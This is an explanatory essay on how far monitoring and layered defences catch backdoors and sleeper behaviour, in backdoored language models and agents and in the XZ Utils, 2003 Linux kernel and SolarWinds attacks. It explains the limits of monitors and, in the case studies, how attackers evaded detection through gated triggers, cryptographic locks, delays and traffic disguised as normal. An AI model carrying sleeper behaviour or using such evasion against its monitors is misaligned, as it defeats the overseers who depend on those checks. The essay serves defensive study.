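# Can monitoring and layered defences catch backdoors and sleeper behaviour in software and AI models?

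## Hidden triggers, monitoring and layered defences

A backdoor is a hidden function in a program or trained AI model that lets anyone who knows its trigger make the system do something its users did not agree to. The trigger is the condition that activates the function, which might be a date, a phrase, a cryptographic key, or a sign that the system has been deployed. The payload is what the system then does, such as accepting a secret login, deleting files or copying out data. Until the trigger occurs, the system works normally, so even people who test it carefully may wrongly trust it.

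Sleeper behaviour, a slightly wider term than backdoor, is harmful behaviour that stays absent until a trigger occurs, whether somebody planted it or it arose in training. In conventional software the two terms mostly coincide, since a programmer writes the hidden branch. They can differ in machine learning, where a model's behaviour comes from its weights, large tables of numbers that training adjusts. A model could in principle end up behaving well under training conditions and badly elsewhere without anyone having intended it.

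Defenders seldom know a backdoor's trigger, so many prepare for its payload instead of searching for the trigger. Runtime monitoring means observing a system in use (its actions, outputs, timing or internal state) and raising an alarm or blocking it. Defence in depth means combining several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. In a February 2026 post on finding backdoors in language models, Microsoft listed four layers for AI: a secure pipeline for building and deploying models, evaluations and deliberate attempts to break them, monitoring in production, and governance that lets an organisation find and fix problems early. Assessing how much these layers can catch requires understanding what kind of thing a backdoor is, some arithmetic, and a theorem about monitors from 2000.

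### One way with the trigger, another way without it

The whole idea fits in a conditional. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it down for AI agents, meaning language models connected to tools such as email, a file system or a command line. In simplified form:

behaviour = malicious policy if T = 1, benign policy if T = 0

Here T is the trigger, which can depend on anything that reaches the system, including the current message, a document the agent retrieves, its stored memory and the names of its tools. Whoever plants such a rule wants the payload to work when T = 1, the system to be as useful as any other when T = 0, and few accidental activations.

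*Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) divides a backdoor in ordinary software into four parts, all of which are needed for it to work: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. The input source, which may be a typed string or the system clock, feeds the trigger, which checks the input. The payload moves the program from its normal state into the privileged one, where the attacker can do or see things the program would otherwise block.

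An ordinary bug can cause the same damage as a backdoor, but exploiting a bug puts the program into a state its author never intended, while a backdoor runs as its author designed it. Thomas and Francillon distinguish the two by comparing the developer's view of the program, the user's view, and the program as it really is. A backdoor is present in the developer's view and in the real program but missing from the user's view. An accidental flaw is missing from both views. Their definition therefore depends on intent, as does that of Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, who requires a mechanism to meet tests of intent, consent and access to count as a backdoor. Some flaws can still be hard to classify, because a careful attacker can plant one that looks like a mistake.

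Intention matters in a more practical way for detection, because someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that tests will miss, whereas an accidental bug isn't designed to avoid them.

In a prompt injection, the malicious instruction is in an email or web page that the model reads, and a model with no hidden rule follows it. With a backdoor, the rule is already in the model and the input only triggers it. Matsuoka points out that the two can leave identical records of what the agent did. They need different repairs, however, because clearing the conversation removes an injected instruction but not a rule in the weights. The distinction is not sharp, since an agent may copy an injected instruction into its long-term memory, where it stays dormant after the conversation ends until its own trigger appears. The system then has a dormant implant even though its weights are clean, and replacing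 the model will not remove it.

### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose that each test meets the trigger with probability p, independently of the other tests. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once, that quantity has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

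If each test has a one in a million chance of triggering the hidden behaviour, a tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 10,000 tests, the tester would have a 99% chance of missing it.

Now suppose the trigger is a secret phrase of ten tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, such phrases, so a tester who tries random phrases needs about 3 × 10^47 tries. At a billion tries a second, this takes roughly 10^31 years.

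That figure assumes that only the exact phrase works, which is often false in trained models. Microsoft found that partial and corrupted versions of a trigger could still set off the backdoors it studied at high rates, and that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. If any one of the ten tokens will do, a randomly chosen token succeeds with probability 10 in 50,000, and 15,000 tests give a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor. Teaching a model an exact trigger may be harder than writing one in software, where string comparison is exact by default.

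Other triggers are harder to find by testing than any phrase. In the formula, p is the chance of meeting the trigger in a test. If the trigger is a date next year, or a sign of real deployment that the laboratory lacks, then p is zero and the chance of missing the trigger in every test, (1 − p)^n, is 1 however large n is. Matsuoka also describes triggers that depend on a particular tool being connected, or on what has accumulated over several turns of conversation, and concludes that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use inside a different agent. A small p in the laboratory does not make the payload rare in use, because the attacker knows the trigger and can supply it on the first day.

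The tester also has to recognise the payload when it appears, which the formula does not account for. If a model responds to a trigger by writing code with a subtle security hole, it can pass a test that contains the trigger because the tester misses the hole.

White-box access, which means being able to inspect a system's code or weights as well as send it queries, gives a searcher more information, but the general problem stays hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the standard backdoor for image classifiers, a small patch of fixed pixels that forces one classification whatever the rest of the picture shows. It proves that deciding whether a given network has such a patch is complete for a complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ. In the more familiar class NP, a proposed solution is quick to check, but here a searcher who guesses the right patch must still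 confirm that it works on every possible image. This worst-case result makes a fast method that succeeds on all networks very unlikely, but it does not rule out methods that find the backdoors people actually plant.

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Runtime monitoring is attractive mainly because the defender can observe one execution at a time instead of searching all possible triggers. The attacker gains nothing until the payload acts, and when it does, the trigger's rarity no longer hides it and a monitor may detect it.

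Observing one execution at a time is also its limit. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers every mechanism that follows the steps of a running program and halts it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most of the access checks in an operating system belong here. Such a mechanism has only the steps so far to go on. It has no information about what the program would do later, or what it would have done on a different input. Three restrictions follow:

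1. The policy must judge each execution by itself, without reference to other executions.
2. Once a partial execution breaks the policy, no continuation may repair the breach, since the monitor cannot wait to find out.
3. Every breach must show after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are what computer scientists call safety properties, meaning they require that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's stock example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this policy has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. Monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. For example, a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it because time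 keeps passing after the program is halted.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that no such monitor can enforce. A scheduling assistant may reveal which hours its user is free but not why the other hours are taken. Suppose the assistant proposes Tuesday when Monday's appointment is a routine meeting and Thursday when it is a confidential interview, though the same hours are free in both situations. Each proposal names a free hour, so neither breaks a rule on its own. The difference between them leaks information about Monday's appointment, and only an observer who compares the two runs can notice it.

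Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect violations of this sort, because each run complies with the policy when taken alone. They also gave the case to nine language models acting as judges. The models almost always approved the leaking behaviour when shown one action at a time, but flagged it when shown the two runs together.

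A defender can get around the theorem by accepting false alarms, for example by blocking every message an assistant sends after it has read the private calendar. Schneider noted that monitors sold as preventing leaks enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, and so forbid some harmless executions. Such a rule would make the assistant much less useful, because people installed it to propose meetings.

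The calendar case has the conditional form of a backdoor, with the confidential interview as T. One execution cannot settle whether a program contains such a hidden conditional. *Is your software on dope?* (2017), a study of code that developers introduce in order to deceive, classes the absence of such code as a hyperproperty, which is a policy about sets of executions rather than single ones. A monitor therefore cannot certify that a system is free of backdoors, but it can stop a payload that breaks a rule which a single run can break. For example, it can stop a payload that deletes the backups, but not one that gives slightly worse answers to one group of users.

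The same limit applies to monitors for AI agents. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) extends Schneider's result to gates that allow or block an agent's actions before they take irreversible effect. His example of an unenforceable policy is that every payment must eventually be confirmed. A sent payment cannot be recalled, and blocking payments in advance would also stop those that would have been confirmed. Monitors can still enforce other kinds of rules. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's whole run and not just each request, so it can require one action to come before another. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests recorded runs against similar written rules, and warns that the more discriminating rules depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to.

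Schneider's theorem also depends on conditions that real systems often fail to meet. The monitor must receive every relevant step and be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The first condition is hard to meet because a rule against sending messages works only if the defender has listed every way of sending one, and some of those may be deep inside the program, where they are easy to overlook.

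### When most alarms are false

Few useful monitors avoid false alarms entirely. Two numbers describe their errors: the miss rate, the share of harmful events that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that it flags. Neither tells an operator what he or she most wants to know when an alarm goes off, which is whether it is real. That depends on how common attacks are, as Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed with Bayes' theorem. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

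P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / (P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I))

Axelsson imagines a modest office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. The probability that a record belongs to an intrusion, P(I), is then 20 in a million. If a detector catches every intrusion record and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If the false-positive rate is one in a thousand, which still sounds low, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. At the stricter false-positive rate, cutting it from 100% to 70% only lowers the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. The false-positive rate has the most effect on this share because harmless events far outnumber harmful ones. The problem is severe for backdoors, because a payload may run only once in the life of a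 system. The formula also applies to an AI agent's actions.

Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills also suggested to Axelsson that people lose trust in a device that is wrong half the time, and that staff in an ordinary office would probably ignore it altogether. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* tries to ease this dilemma with rules based on waiting times, though waiting can give a fast payload time to do damage.

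### Layers, and what they share

Several safeguards together can miss far fewer attacks than any one of them alone. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

The benefit of combining layers depends on their failing independently. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and half of each layer's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three. That cause alone lets through 5% of attacks. The layers' other misses coincide only about once in 8,000 attacks, so the total miss rate is just over 5%, some fifty times the 0.1% expected from independent layers. Adding more layers with the same weakness barely helps. Ten of them would still miss 5% of attacks, while ten independent layers would miss one in ten billion. Even if only 1% of each layer's misses had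 the shared cause, the three layers together would miss about 0.2% of attacks, double the rate for independent layers.

A single flood can disable three pumps in the same basement. Engineers studied such common cause failures long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling them to an American reactor safety study of 1975, and credit the nuclear industry with much of the method.

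Backdoors are a harder problem than accidents such as floods, because an attacker can choose where to strike. The 5% above is an average over all sorts of attacks. An attacker who knows the layers can look for the gap they share and send every attack through it, which pushes the combined miss rate towards 100%. Matsuoka gives an example in which prevention and recovery fail together. If one hidden rule reaches a whole fleet of agents, and those agents hold credentials for the backups, the payload can destroy both the data and the means of restoring it.

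Adding layers also increases false alarms. If each of three independent safeguards flags 1% of harmless events and any single flag counts as an alarm, the stack flags nearly 3% of them. By the base-rate formula, this lowers the share of alarms that are real. A defender can cut false alarms to about 0.03% by requiring two of the three safeguards to agree, but if each one misses 10% of attacks, the stack's miss rate rises from 0.1% to 2.8%.

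A layer adds protection mostly by observing something that the other layers do not. Schneider shows that monitors in tandem enforce all of their policies at once, but a conjunction of safety properties is still a safety property, so no number of single-run monitors will catch the scheduling assistant. Ray proves a statistical counterpart. For a one-step decision and a given body of information, there is a best achievable trade-off between misses and false blocks, and no committee of judges with the same information can beat it. A second monitor that reads the same log as the first can correct the first one's misreadings, but it cannot supply information missing from the log. Experiments are needed to determine whether the safeguards used for AI models fail independently.

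### Five conditions

The argument for relying on monitoring and layers can now be put exactly. A defender need not know the trigger, since some layer will catch the payload before it does its damage, provided that:

1. Effect: the payload has an effect.
2. Visibility: the effect passes through a channel that somebody or something watches.
3. Distinguishability: in that channel it looks different from normal activity.
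4. Timeliness: the alarm comes, and somebody acts on it, before the damage is done.
5. Independence: the layers do not all fail together.

The first condition seems easy to meet, because a payload without any effect does no harm. Defenders can also prevent harm by blocking the effect. Matsuoka observes that for a planted rule to leak a secret, the system needs access to the secret, the trigger, authority to act, a route out and somebody to receive the result. Removing any one of these stops the leak, even if nobody has detected anything. For example, a model on an isolated machine cannot send data out, whatever its weights contain. Effects are harder to monitor when they are part of the system's ordinary output, such as bad advice that a person acts on, because much of the effect then happens where no monitor is running.

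Visibility is Schneider's requirement that the monitor receive every relevant step. If the attacker is competent, I would expect most of the trouble to come from distinguishability, because a backdoor is designed to be a normal function of the program. A secret login, for example, is still a login. Timeliness applies to people as well as machines, so an alarm that an exhausted operator dismisses fails the fourth condition even if the detector worked perfectly.

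Independence is the only one of the five that concerns the whole stack rather than a single layer. It matters a great deal unless one layer is nearly perfect. The importance of each of the five also varies by system. A payload that slowly copies out documents leaves weeks to act on an alarm, while one that wipes a disk leaves seconds. Each of the following cases, first from software and then from machine learning, tests all five, and its record shows which safeguard detected the behaviour, by what signal and after how long.

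## XZ Utils: a backdoor found through slow logins

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was investigating slow logins on some of his machines, which ran a development version of Debian, a large Linux distribution (an operating system bundled with thousands of programs). He traced the delay to liblzma, a compression library from the XZ Utils project, and found a backdoor in it. He made it public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The backdoor let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*).

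### A helpful co-maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for years as an unpaid hobby. Only about ten people were active in the project's chat channel, and *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) suggests that its small size made it attractive to the attackers. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful patches in October 2021. In spring 2022 two other correspondents, probably invented, complained on the mailing list that the project was too slow and pressed Collin to hand it over, which he gradually did. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 was making official releases.

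The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch, when Jia Tan added the backdoor's machine code to the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Developers test a compression library on odd and damaged files, and the project's notes had long explained that many of these were made by hand, so nobody expected readable source code for them.

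The machine code did nothing until it was unpacked and built into the library. Developers work in the public repository, where Git records every change, but many distributions build each program from an archive that its maintainer packs for the release. These archives usually contain extra files that help with the build, and Jia Tan altered one of them so that it extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma. The altered file was in the archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 but never in the repository. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), notes in *xz backdoor* that the planted test files are harmless without it. Somebody who read the whole repository would therefore have found no sign of the backdoor except unreadable test data.

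### From a compression library into the login service

SSH is the standard way to log in to a Linux server remotely, and sshd is the program that handles these logins. The original sshd does not use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions modify sshd to send notifications to systemd, the service manager that starts and stops programs. The modified sshd loads the library libsystemd, which at the time loaded liblzma, so code in liblzma ran inside sshd with sshd's privileges. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification, so the attack could not reach their login service this way.

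The backdoor still had to take over part of sshd's work, and it used a feature called ifunc to do so. Ifunc lets a library choose between versions of a function as a program starts, for example to use the fastest one for the processor. Making this choice requires running some of the library's code very early, while the program's table of function addresses can still be changed. The backdoor used that moment to replace the address of RSA_public_decrypt, which sshd calls when it checks a login key, with the address of its own code. Someone calling himself Hans Jansen had contributed ifunc support in June 2023, ostensibly to speed the library up. Cox found no trace of him online apart from this work and a later request that Debian adopt the backdoored version.

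### Two gates

The planted code could do harm only if two separate conditions were met. The first was that the environment had to pass a set of checks before the backdoor would install itself. During the build, the script continued only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux with the GNU compiler and linker, and only when making a Debian or RPM package (the formats that Debian and Red Hat use). When a program loaded the finished library, the code checked that the program was /usr/sbin/sshd, that certain debugging settings were off, and that the TERM variable, which terminals normally set, was absent. Anyone who compiled the library by hand, or started sshd from a terminal to examine it, saw normal behaviour. Freund thought the package condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

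The second gate was a cryptographic check at each login. Once installed, the backdoor examined the key offered and ran a hidden command only for someone who held a particular private key, passing other logins to the normal code. As with any cryptographically locked trigger, an outsider could have sent test logins for years without setting it off, so p in the earlier testing formula was effectively zero. Freund found the backdoor without seeing its payload run, and he had not yet worked out what the code was checking for when he published his report.

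### What each layer saw

The first defence was maintainer review, and Collin was reviewing someone he had worked with for two years. After the attack, he described a near miss in a review of Jia Tan's changes on Tukaani, the project's website. Before the release of version 5.4.5, Collin noticed that the files in Jia Tan's archive had the wrong ownership and permission settings. When he asked about it, Jia Tan would not admit to the simple mistake that seemed the most likely explanation. Collin then compared the archive with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead. That archive was clean, but the same comparison on version 5.6.0 would have revealed the altered build file.

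Automated tests probably opened the planted files. Freund believed that no test in 5.6.0 used them, but Collin points out that the project's test script selects files by name pattern, so any file added to the folder gets a decompression test. That test only checks whether the file unpacks correctly, not what its contents might do elsewhere. Google's OSS-Fuzz service also tested the library by feeding it large numbers of malformed inputs. In March 2023 Jia Tan had its bug reports redirected to his or her own address, and in July switched off ifunc in its builds. Cox acknowledges that the second change may have been innocent. It may also have made little difference, because the build step would have added the backdoor only to Debian and RPM packages.

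The distributions then packaged the new version. Debian added 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February, two days after its release, while Jia Tan was emailing a Fedora packager to get it adopted there too. A packager who checked the archive's digital signature would have found it valid, because Jia Tan had made both the archive and the signature. A Debian developer's audit, *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto), explains that a valid signature only proves that some key signed the file.

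Valgrind, a program that runs other programs and reports when they misuse memory, did raise an alarm. On 4 March, nine days after the release, Valgrind errors began appearing on Red Hat's distributions in a function called _get_cpuid, which was the backdoor's entry point. The hidden code had been written for a different memory layout. On 8 March Jia Tan published a change that claimed to fix the errors but was a distraction. The claim was more believable because ifunc also had a genuine bug, which had caused crashes on Gentoo. The next day Jia Tan made the real repair by replacing the two test files that contained the attack code, explaining that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

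The Valgrind alarm therefore met three of the five conditions from the previous section: the code had an effect, somebody saw it, and it looked abnormal. The alarm failed because the attacker, Jia Tan, was the person who responded to it. Jia Tan could also approve changes, received the fuzzing reports, and packed and signed the archives. Collin's trust in Jia Tan was a common cause that weakened review, testing, packaging and bug handling together, although these were nominally separate layers.

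Users were the last layer of defence, and Freund was one of them. He had also seen Valgrind errors, but he investigated because sshd was slow. A login attempt under a made-up user name failed after 0.299 seconds with a clean library and after 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The extra half second came from the backdoor installing itself. Each time sshd started, the backdoor searched tables of function names in memory for the function it was designed to replace, and this search was slow. The delay therefore appeared even when nobody tried to log in. On an older machine of Freund's, sshd took about 0.5 seconds to print its help text with the backdoor active and about 0.01 seconds without it.

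The environment checks, which the attacker had added as a precaution, then helped Freund. Setting the TERM variable was enough to keep the backdoor from installing itself, so he could run the same program with the code active and inactive, record both runs at the level of individual processor branches, and look for the point where they diverged. The theorem about monitors in the previous section doesn't cover this kind of comparison, because it concerns observers who see only one run at a time.

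### Monitoring or luck?

The case can be read as a success for runtime monitoring. Review, testing and signature checks had all missed the backdoor, but Freund caught it 33 days after the first infected release by watching the running system. He did not need to know the trigger, and he found the backdoor before most servers had the code.

But nobody was monitoring for backdoors. The Intercept (2024) describes Freund as finding this one inadvertently, and the Debian audit calls everyone extremely lucky that he cared enough about a half-second delay to investigate it. The delay was also avoidable. Elastic Security Labs' *500ms to midnight* judges that the malicious code was not yet in its final state and that careless mistakes may have exposed it early. If the backdoor's search had been faster, Freund would have had only the Valgrind errors to go on, and version 5.6.1 was meant to remove those.

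Freund's choice of whom to tell mattered as well as his curiosity. Jia Tan had taken five days to answer the Valgrind errors with a new version. A complaint about slow logins, sent to the XZ project in the usual way, could have reached the same person and led to another quiet repair. Freund first suspected somebody had tampered with Debian's package, so he sent a preliminary report to Debian. He later told a private list for distributions, and he filed no bug with the XZ project because the project itself seemed to be involved.

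The discovery was partly luck, but staged release made it more likely. Distributions release new software in stages, and the infected versions had reached mainly pre-release branches such as Debian unstable and testing and the Fedora 40 beta. Many people who run these branches are developers who expect problems and know how to investigate them. The side effect occurred every time sshd started on an affected machine, so any of them could have noticed it. Staged release also limited the damage during the month it took to find the backdoor, which is why Elastic considers the real-world impact relatively minor.

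Another change might have stopped the attack even if nobody had detected it. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma, as part of an effort to reduce its dependencies, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks this would have defeated the attack, because it removed the compression library's route into sshd. He reports speculation that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried, which might explain some of the mistakes.

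After the disclosure, Elastic wrote a rule that raises an alarm when sshd starts, launches another program and exits with an error, all within a second. The rule matched simulated use of the backdoor. It does not depend on the secret key or on XZ, so a defender could in principle have had such a rule in place beforehand. But an attacker who kept the connection open for longer than a second would have escaped it, and the attacker's command would already have run by the time the rule raised an alarm.

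The case is good evidence that watching a running system can reveal what earlier checks miss, but it provides almost no evidence of how often this happens. A similar backdoor with a quicker search might still be undiscovered, and so missing from any list of such cases.

### Copies that stayed in circulation

Debian withdrew the infected version on 28 March 2024, the day Freund reported it privately, but this did not remove the copies people had already made. Many developers distribute software as Docker images, which bundle a program with the parts of an operating system it needs. *Persistent Risk* (August 2025), by the security company Binarly, reports that 12 Debian images on the public site Docker Hub still contained the backdoor more than sixteen months after its disclosure. Binarly found more than 35 infected images when it included those that other people had built on top of the Debian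 images. Four of the images built on top were the latest versions available.

The true number is probably higher. Binarly searched for Debian-based images in only a hand-made list of likely repositories, out of nearly 12 million on Docker Hub. It did not check images from Fedora or openSUSE, which had also distributed the backdoor. Debian declined to remove its images because they were out of date, as TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* also reports. Binarly only partly accepts that reason but concedes that the danger is limited, because exploiting an image requires the attacker's key, a network connection to the container and a running SSH service inside it.

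### The kernel backdoor of 2003

Two decades earlier, somebody had tried to plant a backdoor in Linux itself, and a gap in the approval records exposed the attempt. In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept the master copy of their code in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so the project also provided a copy in an older system, CVS. Every change in the master copy came with a pointer to the record of its approval. On 5 November, according to Freedom to Tinker's *the linux backdoor attempt of 2003* (2013), Larry McVoy, who ran BitKeeper, noticed a change in the CVS copy that had no such pointer and was not in the master copy. Somebody had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it.

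The change added two lines to wait4, a function that programs use to wait for other programs to finish. The lines looked like a routine check for an invalid combination of options, but one part read "current->uid = 0", where a normal check would have had two equals signs. The single equals sign made the user number 0, the root user, instead of checking whether the user already was. Any program on the machine that called wait4 with the right invalid options would have gained complete control.

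Even McVoy had not seen what the line did when he raised the matter. After another developer pointed it out, McVoy (2003) replied in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, "Good eyes, I missed that." The check had caught the backdoor before anyone understood the payload or ran the code. In the same thread, Dilger (2003), a kernel developer, thanked McVoy for the paranoia that had led him to add extra checks.

Accounts differ slightly on what the check detected. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) also attributes the discovery to the missing link to an approved change, while Maxwell (2003), on a security mailing list for the NetBSD operating system, understood that a file on the public server no longer matched the last copy sent there. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* says the scripts that exported the code from BitKeeper to CVS caught the backdoor. It advises people to refresh any copy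 made "since yesterday", which suggests the backdoor lasted about a day. Debian's public vulnerability tracker entry, *CVE-2003-1161*, records that it never reached a release.

McVoy's comparison was a provenance check, which verifies how software was made and from what, rather than what it does when it runs. A rare trigger doesn't hide a backdoor from such a check, because the check doesn't need to run the code. Even if the attacker in 2003 had locked the payload behind a secret key, the two copies would still have differed. The check works only if the defender has a trustworthy copy to compare with and the attacker can't change both copies.

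### What a comparison would have found in XZ

The altered build file was the same sort of discrepancy as the one in 2003, since it was in the release archive but not in the repository. A routine comparison of the two could have exposed it on the first day. But archives differ from repositories for many innocent reasons. Maintainers add manual pages, translations and generated build scripts, and XZ's clean archives contain a lot of this material. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* says that auditing these differences is hard and boring for people, and that the lack of such auditing was one factor that enabled the attack.

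Reproducible builds allow comparison without reading every difference. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Comparing these files exposes a build server that secretly adds something to the program. This comparison alone would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because everyone who built a Debian package from Jia Tan's archive would have obtained the same infected library.

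*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) therefore proposes building XZ twice, once from the maintainer's archive and once from a snapshot that the hosting site GitHub makes of the repository. Additions to the archive such as manual pages do not affect the compiled library, so if the two libraries differ, something suspicious has probably entered the build. Malka also describes a remedy that the PostgreSQL database project uses, which is to make the archive itself reproducible so that anyone can recreate it from the repository and check that the maintainer packed it honestly.

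The double build could have missed the backdoor because of XZ's first gate. NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, had shipped the malicious version of XZ because it needs the program before it can build from the repository. But the hidden build step acted only when it was making a Debian or RPM package, so a comparison inside NixOS's own build system could have produced two clean, matching libraries. To catch the backdoor reliably, the defender would have had to repeat the build as Debian or Fedora did it. The method can also fail if the compiler is compromised, since it could put the same backdoor into both builds, as Ken Thompson described in 1984.

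Neither comparison would have flagged the test files, because they were in both the repository and the archive, and an authorised maintainer had put them there. In *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories*, posted to a Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat (2024) argued that if Debian had built from Git, the attacker would have put the build step in Git too. Another participant replied that closing the gap between the repository and the archive could still help, because more developers now build and test from the repository. Changes there also appear with an author, a date and an explanation, which makes an odd one easier to challenge.

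A smaller piece of Jia Tan's sabotage supports Bernat. On 28 February 2024, a change to the public repository added a stray full stop to a short test program. The build used this program to check whether the system supported Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The full stop made the test fail every time, which silently turned the protection off. The records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the typo. Moving the malicious build step into the repository would have made it more visible, but one hostile change had already gone unnoticed there.

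A defender can also compare the compiled library with its previous version, which can reveal hidden code wherever it came from. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on XZ with two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini. Each model summarised the differences between the compiled libraries of versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, then judged from its own summary and the other's whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 classified the change as malicious from either summary. GPT-5 mini did so from GPT-5's summary, but classified the change as harmless from its own. The test took place more than a year after the attack became famous, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it. Testing one infected library also doesn't measure the false-positive rate, which would have to be very low for a distribution to check every update to thousands of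 packages this way.

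## SolarWinds: partial sightings that nobody joined up

In 2020 thousands of organisations installed a backdoor as part of an ordinary update to Orion, a program for monitoring and managing computer networks. SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes Orion, had signed the update without knowing about the backdoor. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, disclosed the backdoor on 13 December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). FireEye called it SUNBURST, and the US government later attributed it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

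Freund found the XZ backdoor 33 days after its first release. SUNBURST went unrecognised for about eight months, even though several organisations noticed signs of it.

### A valid signature on a tampered file

The attackers entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). They first inserted test code into Orion, and in February 2020 they began adding the backdoor. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* says the attackers tampered with Orion during the build process, in which a company compiles its source code into the program it ships. The entry on the attack in CNCF's catalogue explains that they had infected the build machine with malware that waited for the build tool to start.

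SolarWinds then signed the finished file as usual. The copy that FireEye analysed had a valid SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds, but the company had signed whatever its build machine produced. Unlike in the XZ case, where the attacker signed the release, the backdoor would have shipped even if everyone involved in the SolarWinds release had been honest and careful.

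A reproducible build could have exposed the tampering, but customers couldn't repeat the build themselves, since Orion's source code is not public.

The infected updates were available from late March to early June 2020. The release notes listed "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements", according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. Prompt updating is standard security advice, so careful administrators were at least as likely as careless ones to install the backdoor. The update came from the right website, with the right signature, for a program the organisation already trusted, so there was nothing to trigger the defences that check software on arrival. Orion was also a useful place for an intruder to start, because a program that manages a network needs access to many of the machines on it.

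### How the backdoor stayed quiet

The attackers hid the backdoor among legitimate code in one of Orion's components, using names that made it look like part of the product. According to FireEye, the backdoor ran a series of checks before contacting anyone. It waited for a random period of 12 to 14 days after its file was written to disk. It ran only on machines that belonged to an organisation's Windows domain, which many isolated test machines don't. It looked for antivirus programs and malware analysis tools, and if it found certain ones, it stopped and tried again later. It also disabled some security services.

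Each check made the backdoor harder to find by testing. An administrator who tried the update on a spare machine for a week would not have seen anything unusual, and neither would an analyst whose tools were on the backdoor's list. In the earlier testing formula, p was zero for both. Staged release had helped with XZ because the slow logins began at once, but this backdoor waited two weeks, so any shorter trial would have missed it.

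Once the checks had passed, the backdoor looked up an internet address that contained an encoded form of the victim's domain name, so the attackers could identify the organisation and choose their answer. Some answers shut the backdoor down for good. Another directed it to a control server that could make it copy files, run programs or restart the machine. The final trigger was therefore the attackers' decision about each organisation, and a tester could observe the triggered behaviour only if the attackers chose the tester's network.

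The backdoor's traffic imitated the Orion Improvement Program, a protocol that Orion itself uses. The control server scattered its commands among strings of letters and digits in what looked like routine technical data. The backdoor saved the information it collected in Orion's own configuration files and paused between lookups for random periods of one minute to nine hours.

### Eighteen thousand installations, fewer than a hundred victims

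In a filing of 14 December 2020, quoted by Krebs on Security (2020), SolarWinds said that Orion had about 33,000 customers and that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed the infected version. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian federal networks, called these organisations "exposed" and used "compromised" only for those whose networks the attackers went on to enter. Brandon Wales, then its acting director, explained the distinction to the Senate in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* (2021). GAO reports SolarWinds' estimate that fewer than 100 customers were compromised. Wales and GAO both count nine federal agencies among the victims.

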